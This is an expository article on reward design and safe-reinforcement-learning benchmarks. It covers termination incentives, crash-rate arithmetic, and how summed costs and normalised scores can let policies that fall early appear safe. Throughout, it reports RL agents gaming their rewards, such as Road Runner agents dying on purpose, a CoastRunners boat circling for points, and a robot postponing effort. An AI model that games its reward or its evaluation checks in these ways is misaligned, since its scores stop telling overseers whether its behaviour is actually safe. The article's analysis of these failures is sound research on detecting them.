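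Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the behaviour of the trained cars, and suspect that trial and error had removed them. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by hand until the car behaved acceptably. But a reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training time used for tuning. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which gives the agent more time to find a fault in it.

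### How many crashes a reward function allows

The two reward functions that pass the first test do badly on a harder one. A parked car never crashes, but it never arrives either, so a sensible reward function has to accept some risk. Knox and colleagues measured how much by finding the *indifference point*, the probability p of a safe arrival at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

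G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives:

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrival) − G(crash)]

Suppose a crash returns −10, staying parked 0 and a safe arrival +10. Then p = 10/20 = 0.5, or one safe arrival for every crash. The researchers convert this probability into a distance:

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of safe trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip that ends in the crash. On a 1 km route, the example gives 1.5 km per collision, so any car that averages more than that between crashes scores better than a parked one.

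The paper's own example uses −5 for the parked car, which lowers p to 0.25 and the distance to 0.83 km. A penalty for idling therefore makes the reward function more tolerant of crashes, even if the collision penalty stays the same.

For the drive through a crowd, p is 0.96. Because the route is only 40 metres long, even this high value permits a crash about every 1.02 km. The intersection reward permits one every 0.11 km.

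For comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. Under all nine reward functions, a car that crashed at this rate would still score higher by driving than by staying parked. Under the strictest, the same would be true of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often.

The comparison is limited because, as the researchers point out, nobody should hold a racing game to real-world standards. A kilometre of crowded junctions is also more dangerous than an average kilometre of road, though that seems unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold difference.

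One objection is that a realistic collision penalty would stop the car from learning to drive. A beginner crashes often, so it would earn more reward by staying parked than by driving, and it would learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a reasonably good driving policy, or guide the learner with carefully designed temporary rewards. They also argue against a lenient penalty, because one that suits a poor driver is too weak for a better one.

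The researchers propose setting the true penalty at a level that reflects acceptable real-world risk, starting training with a smaller penalty, and raising it to the true value as the car improves. This separates what the task requires from what helps the agent learn. They leave it to future work to show that a car can learn under a reward that passes their tests.

### A robot arm that always collided

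In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) reports a case in which the learned behaviour itself collapsed. A simulated robot arm had to move its hand to a goal past two upright pillars that it could not sense. The pillars stayed in nearly the same place, so the arm could learn their positions by trial and error. Every straight line from the starting position to a goal passed through at least one pillar.

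At each step, the arm lost 0.05 points plus its distance from the goal in metres. Reaching the goal earned 5 points and ended the episode. Hao wanted to test an extra penalty, called an *artificial potential field*, that applied within 8 cm of a pillar and grew as the hand came closer.

In preliminary runs, a collision also ended the episode. Without the potential field, the arm's collision rate rose to 100% during training. Hao treats this as a failure to learn and cites it as the reason for changing the design, but does not explain why it happened.

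The termination incentive is a plausible explanation, though this is an inference. Suppose the preliminary runs used the same reward values as the main experiment, and the hand started 40 cm from the goal. Staying there for the full 100 steps would return −45, hitting a pillar after about four steps would return roughly −1.5, and reaching the goal in about ten steps would return roughly +3. An arm that has not yet learned to reach the goal would therefore score over 40 points higher by hitting a pillar than by staying still, much like the untrained robot in the building with a stairwell 40 steps away.

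The arm could also have failed without any such incentive. The distance penalty draws the hand towards the goal, and a pillar blocks every direct route. If each collision ends the episode, the arm may never explore the space beyond the pillar.

*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, shows this kind of failure in a small grid. The goal was eight steps from the start, a pit was four steps away, and reaching either ended the episode. Entering the pit was the best policy only if its reward exceeded 7.774 points. With a smaller pit reward, the best policy was still to go to the goal, which had a value of 6.38, compared with about 4.0 for the pit. The agent nevertheless learned to enter the pit, because its episodes usually ended there before it could discover the goal. The exercise recommends computing the best policy separately and comparing it with the learned one, since behaviour alone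 does not show why the agent enters the pit.

A collision rate of 100% is consistent with either explanation for Hao's arm. To separate them, one could repeat the preliminary runs and penalize each collision by the total losses it avoids. If the arm still collided every time, the termination incentive could not be the whole explanation.

### Raw success and safe success

In the main experiment, Hao let the episode continue after a collision. The hand could pass through the simulated pillars, losing 0.2 points for each step inside one. The arm now learned to reach the goal, but often by going through a pillar.

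The collision penalty was small compared with the points lost by taking a detour. When the hand is 15 cm from the goal, one extra step subtracts 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2 points, as much as a step inside a pillar. The ordinary success rate also stopped being a measure of safety. It stayed near 100% even for policies that collided in 80% of episodes, because an arm that went through a pillar still reached the goal.

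Hao therefore used the *safe success rate*, the share of episodes in which the arm reaches the goal without any collision:

safe success rate = P(reaches the goal) − P(reaches the goal and collides)

An arm that avoids the pillars but never reaches its target also fails by this measure, although the collision rate alone would give it a perfect score.

Hao trained every arm with pillars of 3 cm radius and then tested it on thicker ones, with no input indicating that the size had changed. The table gives the average safe success rates for three pillar sizes.

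| Reward | Training runs | 3 cm | 4 cm | 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No field, collision penalty 0.2 | 30 | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| No field, collision penalty 5 | 10 | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| No field, collision penalty 10 | 10 | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| With field, collision penalty 0.2 | 30 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Without the field, the arm learned to pass within about 1 cm of the pillars, which was safe at their original size but led to collisions once they grew. With the field, the arm kept about 4.8 cm away.

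Making the penalty 25 times larger had almost no effect on this gap. Making it 50 times larger widened the average gap to 1.7 cm, but only two of the ten arms still had a safe success rate of at least 50% with the thickest pillars, compared with all 30 arms trained with the field.

This is because a collision penalty, whatever its size, is the same for a near miss as for a wide detour, so the step cost favours the shortest path that avoids contact. At the training size, the largest penalty reduced collisions from 6.5% of episodes to 1.0%, but it gave the arm little incentive to leave room for a change it had never encountered.

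Hao tested the larger penalties only in the version where episodes continued after a collision, so these results do not show whether a larger penalty would have prevented the original collapse. Hao does not rule out that a still larger penalty would create a safety margin, although such a penalty might discourage the arm from reaching for the goal.

The field also made paths about 19% longer, and at the end of training the arm reached the goal in 93.5% of episodes, compared with 99.0% without the field. Hao's measure combines collisions with failures to reach the goal, so readers also need the collision rate to tell them apart.

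### Agents that learned to end the episode

The clearest termination incentive in a trained robot comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at a chosen speed without wasting energy. Its reward at each step was

3 − speed error − 0.37 × energy use

A fall ended the episode. The researchers included the 3-point alive bonus specifically to keep the robot from settling on early termination.

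The bonus worked for their main design, in which the learned policy chose the timing of the steps and a conventional controller handled balance. They then tried the same reward on a simpler policy without that controller. This policy used much more energy, especially early in training, so most of its rewards were negative. The training algorithm learned to maximise the return by ending each episode early.

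The sign of the reward depended on how well the robot could already walk, so an alive bonus that was large enough for one controller was too small for another on the same robot. With no speed error, the reward turned negative when the energy term exceeded 3 / 0.37, or about 8.1. Yang and colleagues cut the energy weight to 0.037, which raised that threshold to about 81 and kept the rewards positive.

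Correcting the treatment of time limits would not have helped here, because the fault was in the return. The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many versions of a policy and favours those with the highest episode scores. It does not learn a value function, so it has no bootstrapped target to correct.

With the smaller energy weight, the simpler policy slowly learned to walk, though jerkily and on only three legs. Another policy, with no built-in walking rhythm, learned only to stand for the whole episode, even after the researchers added rewards for good posture. Standing loses about 1 point per step for speed error but still receives the 3-point bonus. Standing may have been the equivalent of waiting in the corridor, but the policy may also have been unable to learn to walk.

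Imitation learning experiments show the same incentive in simpler tasks. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, agents with always-positive learned rewards ran until the time limit in every task. In the GoToDoor task, which had several possible endings, agents with always-negative rewards had shorter episodes than agents with the paper's neutral rewards but succeeded less often. An evaluator who looked only at speed would have preferred the agents with always-negative rewards despite their lower success rate.

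*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI model that checks and repairs its own pictures. The model generates an image and then either edits it or declares it done, which ends the episode. In the version that worked best, declaring a wrong image done incurred a 0.5-point penalty, and declaring a correct one done earned nothing beyond the reward for the image's quality. Leaving quality aside, stopping when an image has a 90% chance of being correct loses 0.05 points on average, and stopping breaks even only when the image is certain to be correct.

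The researchers then added a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty for editing one. These changes lowered the break-even confidence from 100% to 50%, and the model began to stop too soon. In 112 of its 116 final failures, it had declared a wrong image done. Accuracy fell from 82% to 79%.

This is a true termination incentive, but it arose because the designers made stopping more attractive, not because each further step was penalized. The evidence comes from one pair of training runs with the same random seed, and accuracy dropped by only three points. The failures are more informative than the drop, since nearly all of them came from stopping on a wrong image.

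### Crashes and delays with other causes

Some agents deliberately die because the game continues afterwards. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that do this near the end of the first level of Road Runner, an Atari game in which the player collects points while running from a coyote. Dying at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of that level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The researchers blocked the usual way of dying there, but after 16 million frames one agent found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote.

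These agents die to keep scoring points, so they have no incentive to end the episode. If the learner treated each lost life as the end of an episode, points scored after a death would no longer count, and the agents would no longer have this reason to die.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with a penalty for dying that exceeded the best possible return by 15,000 points, so that dying could never be worthwhile. Deaths became much rarer, but the rate did not appear to fall to zero. In a similar experiment with the game Pong, they traced the continuing failures to forgetting. Once an agent had learned to avoid a dangerous area, it rarely experienced the penalty and gradually forgot to avoid the area. Repeated crashes therefore don't prove that crashing raises the return.

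Other agents exploit a reward by keeping the episode going. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, retells the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. An agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, so, like the corridor robot with a reward of +1 per step, it had a reason to keep the episode going. It repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

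Removing a termination rule can also lead to unwanted behaviour. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid whose episodes normally ended if its body dropped too low. When researchers removed that rule to see what other ways of moving would emerge, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to slide along on its hips.

A time limit can create a different loophole. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot received its main reward at the end of the episode for reaching a target. Small penalties for effort and rough movement applied throughout and were larger when it walked, so the robot learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint.

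The robot delays because its rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.99, a penalty at step 100 counts 37% as much as the same penalty at step 1, so the robot gains by postponing the effort. Waiting does not end the episode sooner or reduce the number of steps needed to reach the target. If an evaluator added up the same rewards without discounting, postponing the penalties would give no advantage.

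## How safe-RL benchmarks define return and cost

Researchers usually inherit their discounting from a *benchmark*, a shared set of tasks and rules for comparing algorithms. The benchmark's designers also choose the sign of the rewards, what counts as cost, whether a violation ends the episode, and how much cost is acceptable. These choices determine whether a policy that ends its episodes early can look better than it is.

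### The benchmarks compared

Many current benchmarks build on Safety Gym, a set of tasks OpenAI released in 2019. Its simulated robots travel to goals among hazards, and touching a hazard adds to a separate cost. Safety-Gymnasium (2023) added more robots and tasks, including navigation tasks and velocity tasks. In the velocity tasks, a robot runs forward and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a library of dozens of safe-RL algorithms, and the library's documentation reports their scores on Safety-Gymnasium.

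Later benchmarks use other settings. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) has six tasks built on the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only first-person images. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) covers industrial planning, such as deciding which power plants to run. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) combines new tasks with ones adapted from Safety-Gymnasium, in a simulator where agents train up to 200 times faster. DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) is for *offline* learning, in which an algorithm learns from recorded episodes and never acts during training.

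| Benchmark | Typical rewards | What adds cost | Does a violation end the episode? | Summing and limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | Progress towards a goal, positive or negative, plus a bonus for reaching it | Contact with hazards | No | Undiscounted sum; 25 in OmniSafe's tests |
| Safety-Gymnasium, velocity | Mostly positive once the robot can walk | Steps above the speed limit | No, but a fall does | Undiscounted sum; 25 in OmniSafe's tests |
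| HASARD, soft mode | Zero or positive | Damage, harmful items, excess load | Usually not | Sum over up to 2,100 steps; about 50 or 5, depending on the task |
| HASARD, hard mode | Zero or positive | As above, with heavier charges in some tasks | Yes in some tasks; a severe setback in others | Limit of 0 |
| SafeOR-Gym | Minus operating expenses, or profit | Broken operating limits | Not in the grid-storage task; truncation is a listed option in the suite | Sum over a finite planning horizon |
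| CRAX | Progress, often with a survival bonus and a penalty for effort | Hazards, speed, height, forbidden foot contact | No, but a fall does for most robots | Undiscounted sum over up to 200–2,000 steps; 25 |
| DSRL | As in the recorded task | As in the recorded task | As in the recorded task | Rescaled return and cost; limit set for each test |

Navigation is marked "No" because its published costs would be impossible if the first contact ended the episode. In one task, a car trained without any safety constraint averages a cost of 374 per episode.

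The same limit can be strict in one task and lenient in another. CRAX uses a limit of 25 for a task of at most 200 steps and for tasks of up to 2,000 steps. If each violating step costs 1, this limit allows violations in 12.5% of the steps in the short task but 1.25% in the long ones. In two CRAX tasks at the lowest difficulty, even an algorithm that ignores cost stays under 25. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses limits of 5 for velocity tasks and 10 for navigation tasks. An algorithm that counts as safe in OmniSafe's results could therefore exceed these limits.

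A benchmark may also define its constraint with one formula and report scores with another. For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint with discounted cost but report the undiscounted sum. Suppose a robot breaks the speed limit on 30 consecutive steps, starting at step 501. The undiscounted cost is 30, which is over the cost limit. With γ = 0.99, the discounted cost measured from the start of the episode is about 0.17.

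### Which returns an early ending can inflate

HASARD largely avoids the termination incentive because its reward formulas never go below zero. They reward items collected, targets hit or depth reached, although the description of one task also includes a one-point penalty for killing a neutral character.

In HASARD's hard mode, ending the episode early deters unsafe behaviour, as it did for the characters in *DeepMimic*. In the Precipice Plunge task, the agent must reach the bottom of a cave. In soft mode it can continue after a damaging fall, but in hard mode the first one ends the episode. Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, with PPO-Lagrangian, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost and raises that penalty while the average cost exceeds the limit.

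| Precipice Plunge, easiest level | PPO return | PPO-Lagrangian return |
|---|---|---|
| Soft mode | 243 | 147 |
| Hard mode | 38 | 194 |

PPO jumps straight down in both modes. This earns a higher return than the safer policy in soft mode, but in hard mode the agent earns points only for its first leap. (The paper describes hard-mode termination as withholding all rewards, but the recorded score evidently includes those earned before the fall.) Ending the episode on a violation therefore ranks the safer policy higher, the opposite of its effect in the corridor.

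Like the corridor, several SafeOR-Gym tasks have negative rewards. In its unit-commitment task, the agent decides when to run each generator, and the reward is the negative of the money spent, including penalties for unmet demand. A separate safety cost measures violations of operating rules, such as restarting a generator too soon. If running the system costs 1,000 an hour, the return for a full day is −24,000, while an episode that ended after six hours would have a return of −6,000.

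The length of the episode protects against this. Ramanujam and colleagues give the task a finite planning horizon, and the simulator repairs many infeasible actions and continues. Their grid-storage task has a fixed horizon and no early termination. But they also list truncation as one of the suite's ways of handling constraints. Ending episodes on a violation in a task with negative rewards, then comparing the raw reward sums, would recreate the corridor problem.

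Even when episodes have a fixed length, the return can be misleading without the safety cost. In SafeOR-Gym's expansion-planning task, the reward is minus the price of new generators and transmission lines, and unmet demand counts only towards the safety cost. An agent that builds nothing therefore gets the best possible return, zero, while leaving demand for power unmet.

In the velocity tasks, ending an episode early can raise the return mainly at the start of training. CRAX's formal definition allows only rewards of zero or more, but some of its reward formulas subtract a penalty for effort, which can make the reward negative. When Tomilin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot called Ant on both benchmarks, its return started near −175 in Safety-Gymnasium and near −10 in CRAX. They attribute the difference to large random actions, which Safety-Gymnasium penalizes in full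 and CRAX limits before applying the penalty. Ant could have raised its return then by falling sooner, as Yang and colleagues' quadruped learned to do. Its return later reached about 3,000 in both benchmarks, and by then falling early would have lowered it. Two of CRAX's robots, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the arm Reacher, cannot gain this way because their episodes never end early.

Trained agents can still have negative returns on navigation tasks. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* page gives results for 16 safety algorithms on a task in which a car has to press buttons. Six stay within the cost limit of 25, and four of those have returns between −0.3 and −2.0, presumably because the car drifted away from its targets. An episode that ended on the first step would have returned about zero and ranked above all four. In the standard task, hitting a hazard does not end the episode,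 so the car has no way to end it early.

DSRL is as vulnerable to policies that score well by ending episodes early as the tasks its data were recorded from. An offline algorithm can't explore to discover that ending an episode early improves its score, but it can copy this behavior from the recorded data.

### Early endings also shrink the summed cost

When rewards are positive, ending an episode early does not raise the return, but it can still lower the total cost. Costs are almost always zero or positive, so a shorter episode has less time to accumulate them.

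In a hypothetical velocity task of 1,000 steps, two robots each earn 3 points per step. The first completes every episode and breaks the speed limit in 3% of its steps. The second falls after 200 steps and breaks the limit in 10% of them.

| Robot | Steps | Return | Cost | Within a limit of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds 3% of the time, stays up | 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 | No |
| Speeds 10% of the time, falls | 200 | 600 | 20 | Yes |

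The second robot exceeds the speed limit more than three times as often as the first and falls over, but it is the only one that counts as safe, so an evaluator who picked the safe policy with the highest return would choose it.

In CRAX's results for the easiest velocity task with a simulated humanoid, the algorithm CRPO has a return of 2,824 and a cost of 29, which is above the limit. FOCOPS has a return of only 228, but its cost of 3.1 is within the limit. The results don't include episode length, so readers cannot tell whether the FOCOPS humanoid kept its cost low by falling early or by moving slowly. In tests by Li and colleagues, none of the algorithms they compared with their own could make the humanoid walk fast enough to reach the speed limit, so its cost stayed near zero.

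Early termination more plausibly explains the results on CRAX's hardest Spider Lift task. A six-legged robot must walk while keeping four of its feet off the floor, and each forbidden contact adds to the cost. PPO has a return of 15.6 and a cost of 136. Five of the safety algorithms count as safe, with returns between 0.0 and 0.1 and costs between 1.1 and 1.6. A robot that fell almost immediately would produce these figures. A robot that balanced in an awkward pose might also produce them, if the penalty for effort cancelled out its other rewards. Episode lengths would distinguish the two cases.

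Some training methods can even give the agent a reason to fall. PPO-Lagrangian effectively trains on

adjusted reward = reward − λ × cost

where λ is the price of a unit of cost. Suppose each step earns 1 point and the robot has not yet learned to avoid a cost of 1 per step. With λ = 3, the adjusted reward is −2, so the robot loses less by falling than by carrying on. If the average cost stays above the limit, λ rises and the incentive grows. The benchmark's original rewards can all be positive, and the agent will still face the corridor's arithmetic during training. This follows from the formula, but the published spider results are too coarse to show that it happened there.

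CRAX's training code applies a different cost limit from its final evaluation. Tomilin and colleagues divide the episode limit by the episode length to get a per-step bound, which they use to adjust λ. For a 1,000-step task with a limit of 25, the bound would be 0.025. If the code compares this bound with the average cost per step, the robot that speeds in 10% of its steps has four times the allowed cost. It would still pass the final evaluation, because its episode cost is only 20.

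### A cost of exactly 25.00

OmniSafe's results include two algorithms, PPOEarlyTerminated and TRPOEarlyTerminated, that stop an episode when its accumulated cost reaches the limit. Ten of their 16 cost entries on the eight navigation tasks are exactly 25.00 ± 0.00, and no other algorithm has an entry like this. In those ten cases, every evaluation episode probably reached the limit and stopped.

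A cost of 25.00 therefore reflects the stopping rule as much as the policy. A robot that reached the cost limit in 50 steps would have the same cost as one that took 900. It would also pass the safety test, because the stopping rule keeps its cost from going above the limit. If deployed without that rule, the robot could keep hitting things.

The returns suggest that the policies did learn something. In the button task described above, the two early-terminated algorithms have returns of 4.5 and 4.3, compared with negative returns for the other four that met the limit. Ordinary PPO earns 17.5 points at a cost of 374. At that rate, it would earn about 1.2 points before reaching a cost of 25:

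17.5 × 25 / 374 ≈ 1.2

PPOEarlyTerminated collected almost four times as much reward as PPO within the same cost budget, so it had learned a different policy, not just PPO's policy stopped early. The comparison is rough because rewards and costs may not arrive evenly through an episode. It also doesn't show what the policy would do after using up its budget, because it never trained in that situation.

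On the velocity tasks, the same two algorithms usually stay well below the limit. Their humanoids have returns of about 6,300 and a cost of 0.00, while PPO's has a return of 9,116 and a cost of 960. The high returns here rule out an immediate fall, so the low costs are more credible.

### The same fall, scored differently

Researchers may use the same simulated robot but disagree about whether a fall ends the episode. In CRAX, HalfCheetah's episode continues whatever position the robot lands in, so it can go on collecting rewards and costs. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) also trains HalfCheetah, but it treats a loss of balance as a fall and ends the episode, so the robot collects no further rewards or costs.

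The cost of a fall can differ even within one benchmark. CRAX uses a two-legged robot, Walker2d, in its velocity and pathway tasks, and a fall ends the episode in both. In the pathway task, the fall also adds a cost, on top of any cost for stepping on hazards. The default velocity cost counts only speeding, so a fall within the speed limit adds no cost and prevents any later cost.

A separate charge for falling helps only if it is large enough compared with the other costs. Suppose the designer of the corridor adds a wet patch to the safe route. The robot needs three steps to cross it, and each costs 1. Falling down the stairwell also costs 1. With a limit of 2, the scores are:

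| Behaviour | Return | Cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | −5 | 1 | Yes |
| Safe route | −30 | 3 | No |
| Wait | −100 | 0 | Yes |

The fall now has the highest return and satisfies the constraint, while the safe route violates it. The mistake is to count wet feet and a fall down the stairs as equally bad when adding up the cost. The fall can add to the cost only once per episode, but a minor violation like wet feet can add to it repeatedly.

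The reward on the failing step also affects the score. The corridor return is −5 if it includes the reward for the step on which the robot falls, and −4 if it doesn't. That one-point difference is a fifth of the return here, though it would matter little over 1,000 steps. Replacing the step's reward with a large penalty makes the difference bigger.

Daneshmand and colleagues avoid some of these ambiguities by counting falls directly. They study robots that hand control to a separate recovery policy when they leave a region the designer considers safe. Compared with ordinary PPO, their method reduced the number of falls during training by factors of 255 for HalfCheetah, 43 for Ant and 21 for a simulated Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. Unlike summed cost, this count does not improve when the robot falls sooner, because shorter episodes allow more falls within a fixed number of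 training steps.

### What DSRL's normalised scores hide

DSRL rescales its scores so that readers can compare tasks whose rewards have very different sizes. The return R becomes a fraction of the range found in the recorded data:

normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Here R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns for the task in the dataset. A score of 0 matches the worst recorded return, and a score of 1 matches the best. Scores outside that range are possible. For cost, the rule is simpler:

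normalised cost = C / d

Normalized cost is the episode cost C divided by the limit d, so a policy counts as safe if its normalized cost is at most 1. When d is zero, adding a small constant to both C and d prevents division by zero.

Suppose someone recorded all three behaviours in the corridor with the wet patch. The lowest return is −100 and the highest is −5. The safe route's normalised return is then

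(−30 + 100) / (−5 + 100) = 70 / 95 ≈ 0.74

and its normalised cost is 3 / 2 = 1.5. The fall gets a normalised return of 1.00 and a cost of 0.50. A reader who saw only these numbers would conclude that the fall was the best policy in the data and that it used half its safety budget. The original return of −5 might at least have prompted someone to ask how a robot could finish in five steps.

If the recordings contained no falls, the safe route would score 1.00, the top of the scale. A policy that fell would then score about 1.36, which would look better than the best recorded behaviour. Rescaling the return does not change how policies rank on a task, so it cannot cause or fix the corridor fault.

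Very different behaviours can also get the same normalised scores. In a velocity task with recorded returns from 0 to 3,000 and a cost limit of 25, the robot that falls after 200 steps in every episode has a return of 600 and a cost of 20, so its normalised scores are 0.20 and 0.80. A robot that never falls gets the same scores if it walks slowly for 1,000 steps, earning 0.6 points per step and speeding in 2% of them.

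Researchers still use DSRL. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report that their method meets the cost limits on every DSRL task they tested. The method uses a stricter standard than DSRL does. It looks for *feasible* states, from which some policy could avoid every future violation, and judges a trajectory by its worst moment instead of by a sum. A trajectory with one violation is then as bad as one with twenty, so an agent cannot improve its rating by ending the episode after the first violation, though doing so would still improve its DSRL cost score.

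### Averaged budgets or zero violations

All of these limits except HASARD's hard mode allow some violations on average, and researchers disagree about whether that is an acceptable definition of safety.

One argument for an averaged budget is that perfect safety is sometimes impossible. In both of their benchmark papers, Tomilin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has imperfect sensors and shares the road with unpredictable pedestrians. A limit that no car can meet doesn't help anyone choose between imperfect cars. Averages also suit costs that add up over time. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) mentions total energy consumption, where using more at one moment and less at another may be harmless.

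They argue that accidents are different and need a limit at every step. If the expected cost at each step is no more than

ε = (1 − γ) × d

then the discounted total cannot exceed d. The reverse does not hold, because a policy can keep the total low and still take a large risk at one moment. With γ = 0.99 and d = 25, ε is 0.25, so even this per-step version of the usual limit would allow a one-in-four chance of a violation at every step.

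In OmniSafe's results for a car travelling to goals, PPO-Lagrangian has a mean cost of 21.7, under the limit of 25, but a standard deviation of 32.1. Since costs cannot be negative, a spread that wide means some runs went well over the limit.

Zhang and colleagues say that when the limit on total cost is close to zero, agents often either fail to improve or still incur some cost, so setting the limit to zero may not work. An episode may contain thousands of steps, and one mistake is enough to exceed a limit of zero. The total also doesn't identify which action incurred the cost.

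HASARD's hard mode produced both of these failures. At the easiest level, PPO-Lagrangian had a return below 1.2 on five of the six tasks, compared with at least 7.5 on each of them in soft mode, and it still had some cost on four of those five. On the sixth task, Precipice Plunge, it had a high return and almost no cost. Tomilin and colleagues suggest starting with a larger cost budget and gradually reducing it to zero, but they leave this for future research.

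Li and colleagues tested an average cost limit of 0.01 per trip in simulated driving. A collision, leaving the road or a serious traffic violation adds 10 to the cost, so the limit allows one such event per 1,000 trips. After training, they tested each policy on 2,000 trips in each of three scenarios. Their method had 14 collisions and road departures at an intersection, 21 at a T-junction and 103 when overtaking. If each occurred on a separate trip, the average costs were about 0.07, 0.11 and 0.52, or between 7 and 52 times the limit. When overtaking, a competing method had 97 collisions, compared with 99 for theirs, but failed to finish 887 of the 2,000 trips in time. Each method was trained only once, so small differences mean little, but no method came close to the limit when overtaking.

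Zhang and colleagues propose a constraint between the two extremes. At every state the agent visits, the expected discounted cost from then on must stay below a small threshold δ. The agent can then react to a danger several steps ahead, while there is still time to brake. They show that if δ is at most εγᵀ, the expected cost at each of the next T steps is at most ε. In their experiments they set δ to 0.1, which they equate with looking at least 100 steps ahead when every violation costs 1.

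This still doesn't guarantee zero violations. A threshold of 0.1 rules out a violation that is sure to happen soon, but it permits a 10% chance of one on the next step if no cost follows. Later cost is also easiest to avoid when the violation ends the episode. A fall that ends the episode adds at most 1 to a robot's expected cost, while a long scrape along a wall may add much more.

Daneshmand and colleagues reject budgets for falls because a single fall can break a robot or injure a bystander. But they accept that no algorithm can guarantee zero falls during training without knowing in advance how the robot and its surroundings will behave, so they aim for as few as possible. This seems more sensible for training than a budget, although somebody still has to decide how many falls are acceptable before the robot goes into use.

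In the original corridor, without the wet patch, a limit on the average cost per episode caps the probability of falling. The usual limit of 25 would have no effect there, because even a robot that fell in every episode would have an average cost of 1.

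## Reward shaping when episodes can end early

Where a cost limit has no effect, only the reward can keep the robot out of the stairwell. Designers often add terms to the reward to help an agent learn, a practice called *reward shaping*. For example, a robot that gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal may never find it, so the designer might also reward it for each metre it gets closer. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed. They describe the agent's reward as the sum of a true reward, which measures the outcome, and a shaping reward, which encourages behaviour that should lead to a good outcome. The shaping reward stops when the episode does, so it also changes what the agent gains or loses by ending the episode.

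Researchers call shaping "safe" if it cannot harm learning, regardless of whether the agent itself causes harm. The usual guarantee is *policy invariance*, meaning that the same policies are optimal with and without shaping.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards carry that guarantee. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, such as minus the distance to the goal. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

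F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The designer can choose any potential function without changing the optimal policy. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

A term without the guarantee can still be harmless in a particular task. In the corridor, adding 0.5 to every step's reward doesn't change how the three behaviours rank, but adding 2 reverses the order. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem by describing the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

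The guarantee comes from a cancellation. Without discounting, the shaping rewards over N moves add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum *telescopes* and the route doesn't affect it. An agent that walks in a circle gains no extra reward. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that earlier shaping schemes lacked this balance. When an area gave a reward on arrival and no penalty for leaving, agents learned to visit it repeatedly.

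### Why the final potential must be zero

All policies start from the same Φ(s₀), but Φ(s_N) depends on where the episode ends, and the agent has some control over that. With discounting, Grześ shows that

shaped return = true return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If a task never ends, γᴺ shrinks towards zero, and so does the middle term. If the episode ends, some of the term remains, and more remains when the episode is short. With γ = 0.99, 95% of the final state's potential remains if the episode ends after 5 steps, but only about 0.004% remains if it lasts 1,000 steps. A mistake in the final potential therefore matters most when the episode ends early.

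Grześ gives an example with two endings, each one move away. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ, where γ is the discount factor. It therefore picks the ending with no true reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and almost every discount factor used in practice is higher than that.

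Two earlier rules for goal states did not solve the problem. Ng and colleagues required zero shaping reward for moves from the goal, but no moves happen there, and the rule does not set the goal's own potential. In his doctoral thesis, Grześ proposed giving no shaping reward on the final move. The sum of shaping rewards then depends on the potential of the state before the ending, which can also differ from one ending to another.

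The solution is to set the final state's potential, Φ(s_N), to 0 whenever an episode stops. The same state can keep its usual potential in any episode that passes through it and continues.

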